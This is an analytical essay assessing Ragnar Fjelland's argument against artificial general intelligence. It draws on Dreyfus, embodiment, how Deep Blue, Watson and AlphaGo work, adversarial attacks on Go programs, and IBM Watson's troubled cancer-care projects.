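# Ragnar Fjelland on AlphaGo, IBM Watson and AI hype

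## The paper and the argument its examples serve

Ragnar Fjelland is a Norwegian philosopher, now professor emeritus at the University of Bergen. In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), he argued that computers will never acquire human general intelligence, and that the best-known successes of artificial intelligence had brought that goal hardly any closer. He discussed three of these successes as "milestones", putting the word in quotation marks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's Watson won the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and the company then tried to develop it to do a doctor's work. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. The journal received Fjelland's manuscript in January 2020, accepted it on 7 May and published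 it in June, so he finished it before OpenAI presented GPT-3, the large language model from which the first ChatGPT descended.

Fjelland distinguishes AI by breadth. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is restricted to specific tasks or areas, such as playing chess, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the generality of human intelligence. An older distinction separates weak AI, which does things that would require intelligence in a person, from strong AI, which literally has a mind. Fjelland classes AGI as weak AI, though close to strong AI, so a machine could meet his definition of AGI without being conscious or working as a human mind does. Readers can easily miss this because he later often writes "human-like intelligence" where his definition suggests "general intelligence", and some of his arguments fit "human-like" better than "general".

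### From tacit knowledge to being in the world

The argument comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and he wrote a report that likened AI to alchemy. The report grew into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). *What Computers Can't Do* traced the AI programme back to Plato's demand that anyone who knows something be able to state it in explicit definitions. By that standard, a cook who works by taste knows nothing, but Dreyfus held that much human knowledge is like the cook's. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had called it tacit knowledge, which people show in what they can do but cannot fully put into words or rules.

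Polanyi's example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. In textbook form, the curvature needed to balance a lean of angle θ is g·tan θ / v², where v is the speed and g is the acceleration of gravity, so doubling the speed cuts the required curvature to a quarter. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not make anyone a better cyclist. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied this point to computers, arguing that experts, unlike beginners, largely do not follow explicit rules. Experts who try to spell out what they do usually drop to a lower level of skill, and a program that follows their stated rules reaches only that lower level.

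Neural networks seem to avoid this problem. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs from examples, without being given any criteria, and the criteria it learns stay as unspoken as ours. Fjelland accepts this for AlphaGo, writing that it "showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge". Strong Go players can often say no more about a position than that it has "good shape", and AlphaGo, which learned from recorded games and from play against itself, can judge such positions too. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) read AlphaGo and its successors in much the same way, as systems whose search is guided by valuations that are stored in learned weights and that no one can state. Fjelland's concession is a large one because he counts tacit knowledge among Dreyfus's main arguments.

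Fjelland then says that AlphaGo's tacit knowledge belongs only to the "world of science", the idealized world Galileo had in mind when he called mathematics the language of the book of nature. In that world, a good enough calculator could work out every other moment from a complete description of one. The everyday human world is different and comes first. Following the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, Fjelland points out that even relativity theory depends on Michelson's experiments, and that experimenters have to move about, handle instruments, read scales and talk to colleagues. He does not explain at any length why Go belongs to the world of science, but the reason is easy to see. A Go position consists of 361 points, each of them empty, black or white. The rules determine what may happen next and who has won, and nothing off the board matters. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic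 Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) similarly distinguishes the "small world" of algorithms, where every problem is well defined, from the "large world" of living things, where most problems are not.

Fjelland argues that general intelligence has to work in the everyday world. He thinks this requires "being in the world", by which he means having a body, growing up, belonging to a culture and acting among people and things. To use Martin Heidegger's example, we have the concept of a hammer because we grew up around people who use hammers and we can pick one up ourselves.

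Fjelland's clearest illustration of what he means by context is a story he borrows from the American writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled and hard-working psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients. Some are close to hysteria, some think of suicide, some hallucinate, and some are sure that people are watching them and will hurt them. He listens to each one and does his best, but they all seem to get worse. Roszak then reveals that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners in the concentration camp. Knowing where they are makes sense of their state at once, which no study of their brain chemistry would have done. Fjelland takes the story to show that understanding people means being able, to some degree, to put ourselves in their place, and that we can do this because we are in the world too.

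The story makes a persuasive case for the importance of context, but a weaker one for the need to have a body. Readers learn the decisive fact from a single word, though most have never seen a camp, and a system that had only read about Buchenwald could supply the same fact. Fjelland would have to answer that the word means something to us only because we have been frightened or hungry ourselves. He may be right, but the story does not establish this.

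In much of the paper's second half, Fjelland makes the same case through causation. Correlation is symmetrical (if A correlates with B, B correlates with A) but causation is not, so one has to intervene to find out which thing causes the other. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 households among the customers of a company that took its water from a polluted part of the Thames, and 37 among those of another company. The figures suggested that the water was to blame. Snow then sealed a pump he suspected, and the epidemic ended. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie hold that machines fail at causal questions because they have no model of reality. Fjelland replies that nobody has one, since every model simplifies, and that machines fail because they have no body to intervene with.

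Intervening does not obviously require a body, though. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence requires grounding, meaning that symbols get consistent meanings from something outside the symbols, and that an agent can find this in a digital environment where it acts and sees the results. They imagine a language model on a server that writes files, runs code, makes its own tools and tries to earn a certain sum of money online. Such a system could learn about cause and effect in that environment. They admit that their conclusion depends on defining intelligence as motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience, and setting emotion and consciousness aside as human properties. They also expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital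 environment is hard to build. Fjelland could reject their definition, but his own definition of AGI requires generality rather than a human inner life, so it would be hard for him to insist on emotion and consciousness.

Fjelland also has some evidence on his side. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, cites findings that the brain structures that control thinking have rich links to those that control sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts build on bodily ones. These findings are about how people think, and they leave open whether a machine could reach the same breadth by another route. Mitchell goes no further than to doubt that reasoning can be separated from the rest of human intelligence.

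The last step in Fjelland's argument is that computers are not in the world. He writes that they will never acquire human-like intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This describes current computers but does not rule out a machine that meets the condition, so it falls short of the impossibility "in principle" that he claims in his abstract. Dreyfus, on whom Fjelland draws, was more guarded. He saw "no reason why, in principle, one could not construct an artificial embodied agent", given components sufficiently like those of a human being, and asked only whether one could do it with a digital computer. He also qualified his pointing out that computers lack bodies with the words "at this stage at least".

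### What the milestones can support

Fjelland makes two claims that need different support. The first is that by 2020 AI research had made very little progress toward AGI. Contests, products and company accounts can all be evidence for or against this. The second is that no computer can ever have general intelligence, so the project is a dead end no matter how long it continues. That claim depends on the philosophy of body and world, and no list of what machines had failed to do by 2020 could establish it. The milestones bear on the first claim, and Fjelland discusses them because they had given people the impression that AGI was close.

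Fjelland relies here on a sentence from his introduction, "Advances in ANI are not advances in AGI", but gives no argument for it. As a definition, it is true but adds nothing to his argument, since a better chess program is only a better chess program. As a claim about research, it would mean that work on narrow systems yields nothing a general system could use, and his own paper contains evidence against that. He reports that DeepMind's approach worked for Go, Atari games and StarCraft, even though each system adapted poorly to change. AlphaGo was a narrow system too, yet by his own account it removed one of Dreyfus's main objections to general intelligence, at least within the world of science, which looks like an advance in AGI.

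The missing argument is probably Dreyfus's own. The first of Mitchell's four fallacies about AI is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Deep Blue's admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it suppose that work since the earliest programs has been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

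This argument is better than Fjelland's bare sentence, but it shows only that we can't assume a continuum, not that there is none. The comparison with the monkey works because we already know that trees do not lead to the moon, and nobody knew the equivalent about AI. To find out, we have to look at what later systems took from earlier ones. Chuma and colleagues follow one such line from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, a system for mathematics. A learned network proposes a solution, an exact checker accepts or rejects it, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) uses the result to adjust the network. Systems of this type now prove open conjectures, which is a considerable advance. Fjelland could reply that mathematics is the purest part of the world of science, which is a good reply on his terms. But it narrows his thesis, which then depends on how much of general intelligence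 lies outside that world.

His sentence also makes trouble for him from the other direction. If success at a narrow task is no evidence for AGI, failure at one is no evidence against it. This follows from the rules of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI is achievable and E some narrow success, say Watson doing well in hospitals. Then

P(H) = P(H|E)·P(E) + P(H|not-E)·P(not-E).

A success and the corresponding failure can change the probability of a hypothesis H by different amounts. Suppose someone gives H an even chance and the success a 10% chance. If the success would raise H to 68%, the failure lowers it only to 48%. But if the success was neither certain nor impossible, and would have left the probability of H unchanged, then the failure must leave it unchanged too. Fjelland nonetheless cites Watson's troubles in medicine and DeepMind's financial losses in a paper against AGI,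 and a reader will easily take them as support for its title.

Fjelland can reasonably reply that he cites the failures to answer the hype. People had taken AI milestones as evidence that AGI was near, and to rebut that inference he only needs to show that Watson, which won a television quiz show, did poorly in medicine. His argument that AGI is impossible rests on the claim that computers are not in the world, and it would be the same if Watson had succeeded. The paper supports this reading. Fjelland says that AGI is "not just a question of time", and in his conclusion he uses the philosophy to explain the failures, saying that people had taken too simple a view of human work, and does not offer the failures as proof of the philosophy.

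The reply weakens Fjelland's argument, however. If nothing a narrow system does can count as progress toward AGI, then "very little progress" is true by definition, and there was no need to examine Watson or AlphaGo. To keep it as a finding about the record, he has to let successes count, including those after 2020. And if his philosophy explains why such projects fail, then successful projects of the same kind are a problem for it.

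Landgrebe and Smith, who also think AGI is impossible, are more careful on this point in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They describe faults in the tests on which language models score well. OpenAI, for instance, stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But Landgrebe and Smith call their own thesis "modal and universal", and the failures of benchmarks "contingent and particular". The audits weaken the case for AGI but are not an argument against it. Fjelland would have made his 2020 paper clearer by saying the same of Watson.

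### Russell and Norvig's objection

Another objection is to Dreyfus's own argument. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, argued that the title of his book was too broad and should have named only systems that follow logical rules and do not learn. Dreyfus wrote when AI mostly meant rules that programmers typed in. In Russell and Norvig's view, he may have refuted that kind of AI, but most of his arguments do not apply to systems that learn.

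Fjelland's concession about AlphaGo already gives up most of the argument from tacit knowledge. It does not weaken the argument from the body, since a network that learns lacks a body just as a list of rules does. Dreyfus also did not go on ignoring networks, and in 1988 he and his brother wrote *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which described two schools of AI, one that used logic and one that used statistics. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, recounts that the brothers defended the holistic inspiration of the networks against the logical school. He adds that one of their worries still applied to networks, namely whether the features a system learns for one task are the relevant ones for another.

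Fjelland (2024) took up the objection in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, an essay on *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Landgrebe and Smith had published before their article. Following Husserl, he holds that the belief in AGI rests more on metaphysics than on science, because Galileo and his successors took the mathematical description of the world for the world itself. A new technique does not change that. He also says that Landgrebe and Smith "show that Dreyfus was basically right", although they take a different approach and mention Dreyfus only in passing. They argue that building a machine that simulates a system requires a mathematical model of the system, and that nobody can make a complete model of a complex system such as the human brain. They conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible.

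Landgrebe and Smith do at least address learning. They argue that good results on training data carry over only if later data come from the same distribution, and that human life does not follow a single distribution. They illustrate the kind of process they mean with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a single player who keeps playing gets the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, and loses about 5% a round.

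But the argument has changed from Dreyfus's claim that computers lack a body to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that we lack a model of the brain, and one can accept either without the other. Their reasoning also concerns machines that simulate the human system, and AlphaGo beat a Go player without simulating one. If, as Fjelland wrote in 2020, AGI needs the breadth of human intelligence but need not be identical to it, then a proof that nobody can model the brain does not rule out an equally general machine that works differently. A system with no guarantee of success in new conditions may still do well in them, and one has to test it to find out how well.

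## Contests: Deep Blue, Watson on Jeopardy! and AlphaGo

Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo each played top human opponents in public, under rules fixed in advance. The results are easy to check, and Fjelland gets most of them right. His argument depends more on how the machines won, because the method determines what else a machine, or its builders, could go on to do.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in six games of ordinary tournament chess in New York in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its makers had filled with chess knowledge. Beginners learn that a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three, but Deep Blue's formula combined more than 8,000 subtler factors, as Nielsen (2016) explains in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*. For example, a rook stuck behind its own pawn counted for less, but only slightly less if the pawn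 could move aside by capturing something. None of this was useful outside chess, and Nielsen notes that computer science went on much as before. Fjelland treats Deep Blue as a plain case of ANI and says that no one would claim it had general intelligence, which is hard to dispute.

### Watson on Jeopardy!

In Jeopardy!, three contestants hear a clue worded as a statement and reply with a question. If the clue mentions a "Father of Our Country" who never chopped down a cherry tree, the right reply is "Who was George Washington?" The first contestant to press a button may answer. A correct reply earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one costs the same amount and lets the others answer. Contestants also have to judge when to keep quiet, because those who press the button for every clue will soon lose money. For Watson's match, IBM and the producers left out clues with pictures or sound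 and clues that the host has to explain.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the software, called DeepQA. It first identified the type of answer needed, such as a country or a film. It then searched a stored collection of texts and databases, without web access, and gathered several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter kept about a hundred. DeepQA searched again for evidence on each one, and more than 50 scoring programs rated what it found. Some counted shared words, and others compared grammar, dates or geography. The answer to one test clue was the country that shares Chile's longest land border. A simple search favoured Bolivia, because a border dispute had often been in the news, but DeepQA ranked Argentina first because the geographical evidence and the more reliable sources supported it.

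A statistical model, trained on clues with known answers, then combined the scores and estimated the chance that the best candidate was right. Watson normally pressed the button only if this estimate was above a threshold. For example, a system might get 40 of 100 clues right if it answered them all. If its estimates were perfect, the 50 clues it was surest of would include all 40, so it could attempt only those 50 and be right 80% of the time. With worthless estimates, it would be right 40% of the time no matter how few it attempted.

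Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson project, recalls that the match took place on 14 January 2011 at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, and aired a month later. Over two games Watson won $77,147, Ken Jennings $24,000 and Brad Rutter $21,600, so Fjelland is correct that Watson won more than three times as much as each opponent. But large bets can decide two games, and Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that so few games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions. Their own tests are better evidence. On clues it had not seen before, Watson could attempt 70% and get about 85% of those right. Past winners had typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85 to 95% of those right, though they also had to buzz in before two rivals.

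Watson's best-known mistake came on the last clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson replied "Toronto". Everyone has to answer the final clue, so the confidence threshold could not keep Watson silent. Its confidence was only about 14%, and it had bet just $947. DeepQA used the category as one piece of evidence among many, which was usually sensible because many Jeopardy! categories are puns (one about ballet was "tutu much"), but few people would have named a Canadian city. Fjelland does not mention the mistake, which would have suited his view that computers lack the background people take for granted. The low confidence and small bet count somewhat against that reading, since Watson's estimate of its own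 reliability was sound.

Fjelland says that Jeopardy! requires a much larger repertoire of knowledge and skills than chess, but he draws no separate conclusion from the quiz and goes straight on to IBM's medical plans. In 2010, before the Jeopardy! match, IBM's team tested DeepQA on questions from TREC, a research competition with more simply worded questions. DeepQA answered 51% correctly without adaptation, and 67% after engineers added components built for TREC and retrained the ranking. Two older systems designed for TREC had scored under 50% there and under 15% on Jeopardy! clues. The system was thus less tied to its game than Deep Blue, though the TREC questions were still short factual ones with answers that someone had written down.

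### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Fjelland notes that people regard Go as even more complex than chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games. For Go the figures are about 250 and 150, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ games. Go was harder for machines, however, because its positions were harder to judge. Programmers could write down roughly what a rook was worth in chess, but nobody had managed to do the same for "good shape" in Go. As Nielsen points out, the number of possible games does not explain the difference, since no computer could search through them all in either game.

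AlphaGo learned to judge positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) published its design in *Nature*, in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They started with a policy network, a 13-layer neural network that takes the board as input and gives each legal move a probability. They trained it to predict the moves of strong players on an internet Go server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

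A copy of this network then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training adjusted the network so that moves from won games became more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day of training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

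AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. When the team trained one on complete human games, the network memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and took only one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

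During play, a tree search combined these parts. In each simulation AlphaGo started from the current position and moved down a tree of possible continuations, choosing at every step the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√(ΣN) / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the move's probability according to the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. ΣN is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. At the end of each path, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of the new position, one from the value network and one from quickly playing the game out with a simpler move-picker. It used this average to update Q along the path. After searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

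Suppose there are only two moves, and c = 1. The search has tried move A nine times, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.40. It has tried move B once, with Q = 0.45 and P = 0.30. Then ΣN is 10, and the scores are

A: 0.50 + 0.40 × 3.16 / 10 ≈ 0.63
B: 0.45 + 0.30 × 3.16 / 2 ≈ 0.92.

The search tries B next because it has rarely tried B so far, even though A has the better average. If B's average stayed at 0.45, B would get four tries in a row before A's score was higher again. When AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the constant was 5, so rarely tried moves got an even larger bonus.

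Fjelland describes AlphaGo's training on human games and its self-play, but leaves out the value network and the search. He contrasts Deep Blue, which evaluated numerous positions, with expert Go players, who in many cases "relied on intuition only". AlphaGo combined search with learned judgement. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but it still needed to look ahead. According to Nielsen, the policy network alone played only at the level of a human amateur. AlphaGo therefore supports Fjelland's concession about tacit knowledge, but its learned judgement reached professional strength only when combined with search.

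Fjelland's figure of 150,000 training games, which he probably took from the Nielsen article he cites, also differs slightly from the one in *Nature*, where Silver and colleagues give 160,000 games containing 29.4 million positions. The difference is harmless, but Fjelland offers the number as an example of how much data neural networks have to handle, and by 2020 that example was out of date. In 2017 DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, though it still needed to play millions of games against itself.

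### The match in Seoul

Fjelland writes that AlphaGo beat "the world champion" in "five highly publicized matches". AlphaGo in fact played Lee Sedol in one match of five games, from 9 to 15 March 2016, and Lee won the fourth. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, gives the score as 4–1 and calls Lee the best player of the past decade, which is safer than "world champion" because Go has several international titles. After the last game, Lee said that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). But in May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

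The game Lee won is the most useful to Fjelland's argument, but he leaves it out. AlphaGo was in a strong position until Lee's move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and it replied with a mistake. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had given that move a vanishingly small probability. It later made some strange moves. The search rule suggests how this could happen. The bonus for exploring a move is proportional to P, so if P is one in ten thousand and c is 1, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.01 even after 10,000 simulations, so AlphaGo could easily devote too little of its search to a good move that people rarely play.

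Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, thinks that many critics have changed their standards to avoid calling a machine like AlphaGo intelligent. The "AI effect" is the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never required intelligence. He writes that before 2016 people thought Go required creative intuition and was therefore beyond machines, and that afterwards critics called it a puzzle or mere mathematics. One of his examples is Kate Crawford, who described AlphaGo's play as "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec replies that one could equally dismiss Lee's play as neurochemical activity. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that are based on sensing an environment and effective in it, and he thinks AlphaGo meets this definition without being self-aware.

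Krašovec does not discuss Fjelland, and only part of Krašovec's criticism applies to him. Fjelland credits AlphaGo with tacit knowledge and does not call it unintelligent. But he resembles two of Krašovec's targets, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who played down the victory because Go has fixed rules and a closed environment. Krašovec replies that this overlooks the imagination people need to play Go well. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that AlphaGo is intelligent, but it does not answer the claim that AlphaGo is narrow. Fjelland did not invent his fallback position after the match, since Dreyfus had been writing about the body for decades, but he did respond to AlphaGo's success by narrowing Dreyfus's argument. Readers may reasonably want to know in advance what a machine would have to do to change his mind.

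### Are game-playing systems brittle?

Fjelland, relying on a 2019 article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, says that DeepMind's approach "lacks flexibility" and that its systems are vulnerable to tiny changes. One of Marcus's examples was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Researchers at the company Vicarious trained a program with one of DeepMind's learning methods and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. The program's scores fell sharply, although a person would hardly notice the change. It had trained with the paddle at only one height, so it had never been rewarded for coping with another.

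Marcus's other example was StarCraft, a strategy game in which players choose one of three races. When he wrote, DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professionals on a single map with a single race. In October 2019, before Fjelland submitted his paper, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached the top league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players, so Fjelland's criticism was partly out of date. But DeepMind had trained a separate agent for each race, which suggests that skill with one race did not transfer easily to another.

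Better evidence for Fjelland came later, from Go itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong open-source program with a design similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in the ordinary sense. In its most effective attack, it let KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. The same attack worked on other leading programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

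In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to remove the weakness. They trained programs on hand-made positions of the dangerous kind, trained them repeatedly against new attackers, and used a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were again variations on the ring.

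These results support Fjelland's charge more strongly than the moved paddle does, because the board and the rules had not changed. They also challenge his philosophical explanation that such systems are limited because their tacit knowledge is restricted to the world of science, since KataGo's knowledge had gaps within that world. Having a body would not obviously have helped it count the free points around a ring of stones. Comparing KataGo with people requires some care, because the attacking program could practise against a fixed opponent for as long as it needed, and no human player has faced such an attack. But a professional who lost to the ring would probably understand the trick after a game or two, whereas KataGo could not learn from a defeat until someone retrained it.

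### What carried over from AlphaGo

Nielsen thought the important question about AlphaGo was whether its techniques would be useful elsewhere. He expected that they would, but warned against concluding that general AI was near. People use the word "intuition" for many mental activities, he wrote, and a network that captures one may fail at others. Answering his question requires distinguishing engineers reusing a method on a new problem from a trained system handling a new problem by itself. Fjelland overlooks such reuse when he writes that advances in ANI are not advances in AGI, and enthusiasts often treat it as if the system itself had generalised.

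AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2018, is a clear case of reuse. Given only the rules, the same learning method mastered chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, and beat the strongest existing programs in each. Deep Blue could not have done this, because its knowledge was specific to chess. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the one that had learned Go could not play chess. MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, did not need the rules for its search, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new standard on 57 Atari games, again with separate training for each. Fjelland mentions neither system, though both appeared before he submitted his paper.

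AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, owes less to AlphaGo than people often think. The 2020 version, for which Hassabis and John Jumper shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024, learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. Unlike AlphaGo, it used neither self-play nor tree search. AlphaGo mostly helped by giving DeepMind experience with large neural networks and confidence in them.

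AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaGo. It treats a mathematical proof as a kind of game in which each step is a move, and the proof language Lean checks whether the moves are legal and whether the proof is complete. Like AlphaGo, it searches ahead. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with a geometry system that solved a fourth, it reached silver-medal standard. Adapting AlphaGo's method to mathematics took a good deal of work. A language model translated a very large collection of problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training, and people had to translate the Olympiad problems before it could attempt them.

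Language models use less of AlphaGo's method. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning and check them, much as AlphaGo Zero had found good moves without copying people. DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo but abandoned it, because a text can continue in far more ways than a Go game and a reliable value model was hard to train. Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a single language model can work on a proof, a program and a letter without separate training for each. Most of that breadth comes from earlier training on a very wide range of human writing, an approach that did not come from AlphaGo.

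## Use in practice: Watson in hospitals and DeepMind's finances

Fjelland covers Watson's use in medicine in a single paragraph. He writes that IBM wanted to turn the quiz winner into a "super-doctor", but some of its projects closed, others "failed spectacularly", and the company ended up with assistants for routine tasks. He fairly summarises his source, Strickland's *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (2019), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. But the projects failed for several reasons, and IBM's main cancer product learned much less from data than the advertising implied. This limits what we can infer about AGI from their failure.

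### IBM's promise and the MD Anderson project

On 17 February 2011, the day after Watson's victory aired, IBM and the speech-recognition software company Nuance announced that they would adapt Watson for diagnosing and treating patients (IBM and Nuance, 2011). They expected their first products in 18 to 24 months. IBM also advertised that it was exploring uses in finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* that the scientist behind Watson was warning colleagues at IBM to be careful about what they promised.

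Strickland notes that the projects IBM announced that day never became products. IBM still roughly met its deadline with other products. In February 2013, IBM, the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering and the insurer WellPoint introduced what *IBM Watson Hard At Work* called "the first commercial products based on Watson". One purpose, far more modest than creating a super-doctor, was to speed up insurers' review of the treatments that doctors proposed.

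The best-known failure was at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Its Oncology Expert Advisor was supposed to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors offer advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). Doctors tested it in the leukaemia department, but it never became a product. University auditors found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million and skirted purchasing rules, as The Cancer Letter reported in *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). The auditors examined contracts and payments, and said they were not judging the system's scientific basis or capabilities. The $62 million is also a poor measure of how badly the software performed, because much of it went to outside consultants.

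The project's leader, Lynda Chin, described its difficulties to the medical news site STAT. Scientific American reprinted STAT's 2017 investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours training Watson to handle the abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand in medical records. The shortage of data was a bigger obstacle. Chin said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many for finding the small groups who respond differently to a drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

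### How Watson for Oncology chose treatments

IBM developed Watson for Oncology separately, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The program then listed possible treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), along with relevant studies.

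This ranking came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, though users could easily suppose that Watson had worked it out from the medical literature or from thousands of patients. One doctor in Florida told his patients that it was like a worldwide consultation. STAT's reporters watched three of the Sloan Kettering doctors teach Watson about bladder cancer, with five IBM engineers across the table. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist pointed out that they had no randomised trial to support every decision, but they still chose colours. Later sessions would reinforce their choices with example cases, but the training took no account of whether the patients in those cases had lived or died.

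Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for breast cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there, and the study Watson displayed was about patients whose cancer had. Kang could not learn from the program why it had chosen the drug. Watson looked up supporting studies separately from making its recommendations, which may explain the mismatch.

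A year later, STAT obtained slides that IBM's deputy health chief, Andrew Norden, had shown to managers in mid-2017. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that old records often reflect outdated treatment, which is a reasonable defence of invented cases. But IBM executives had been telling customers that the advice was based on real patients' data.

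The most alarming example in the slides was a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab, which carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that this case was part of IBM's testing and that no real patient had received the advice. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed. This goes further than the evidence, because STAT reported only that the slides did not mention any harm. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, 230 hospitals using its cancer and genomics products, and more than 84,000 patients.

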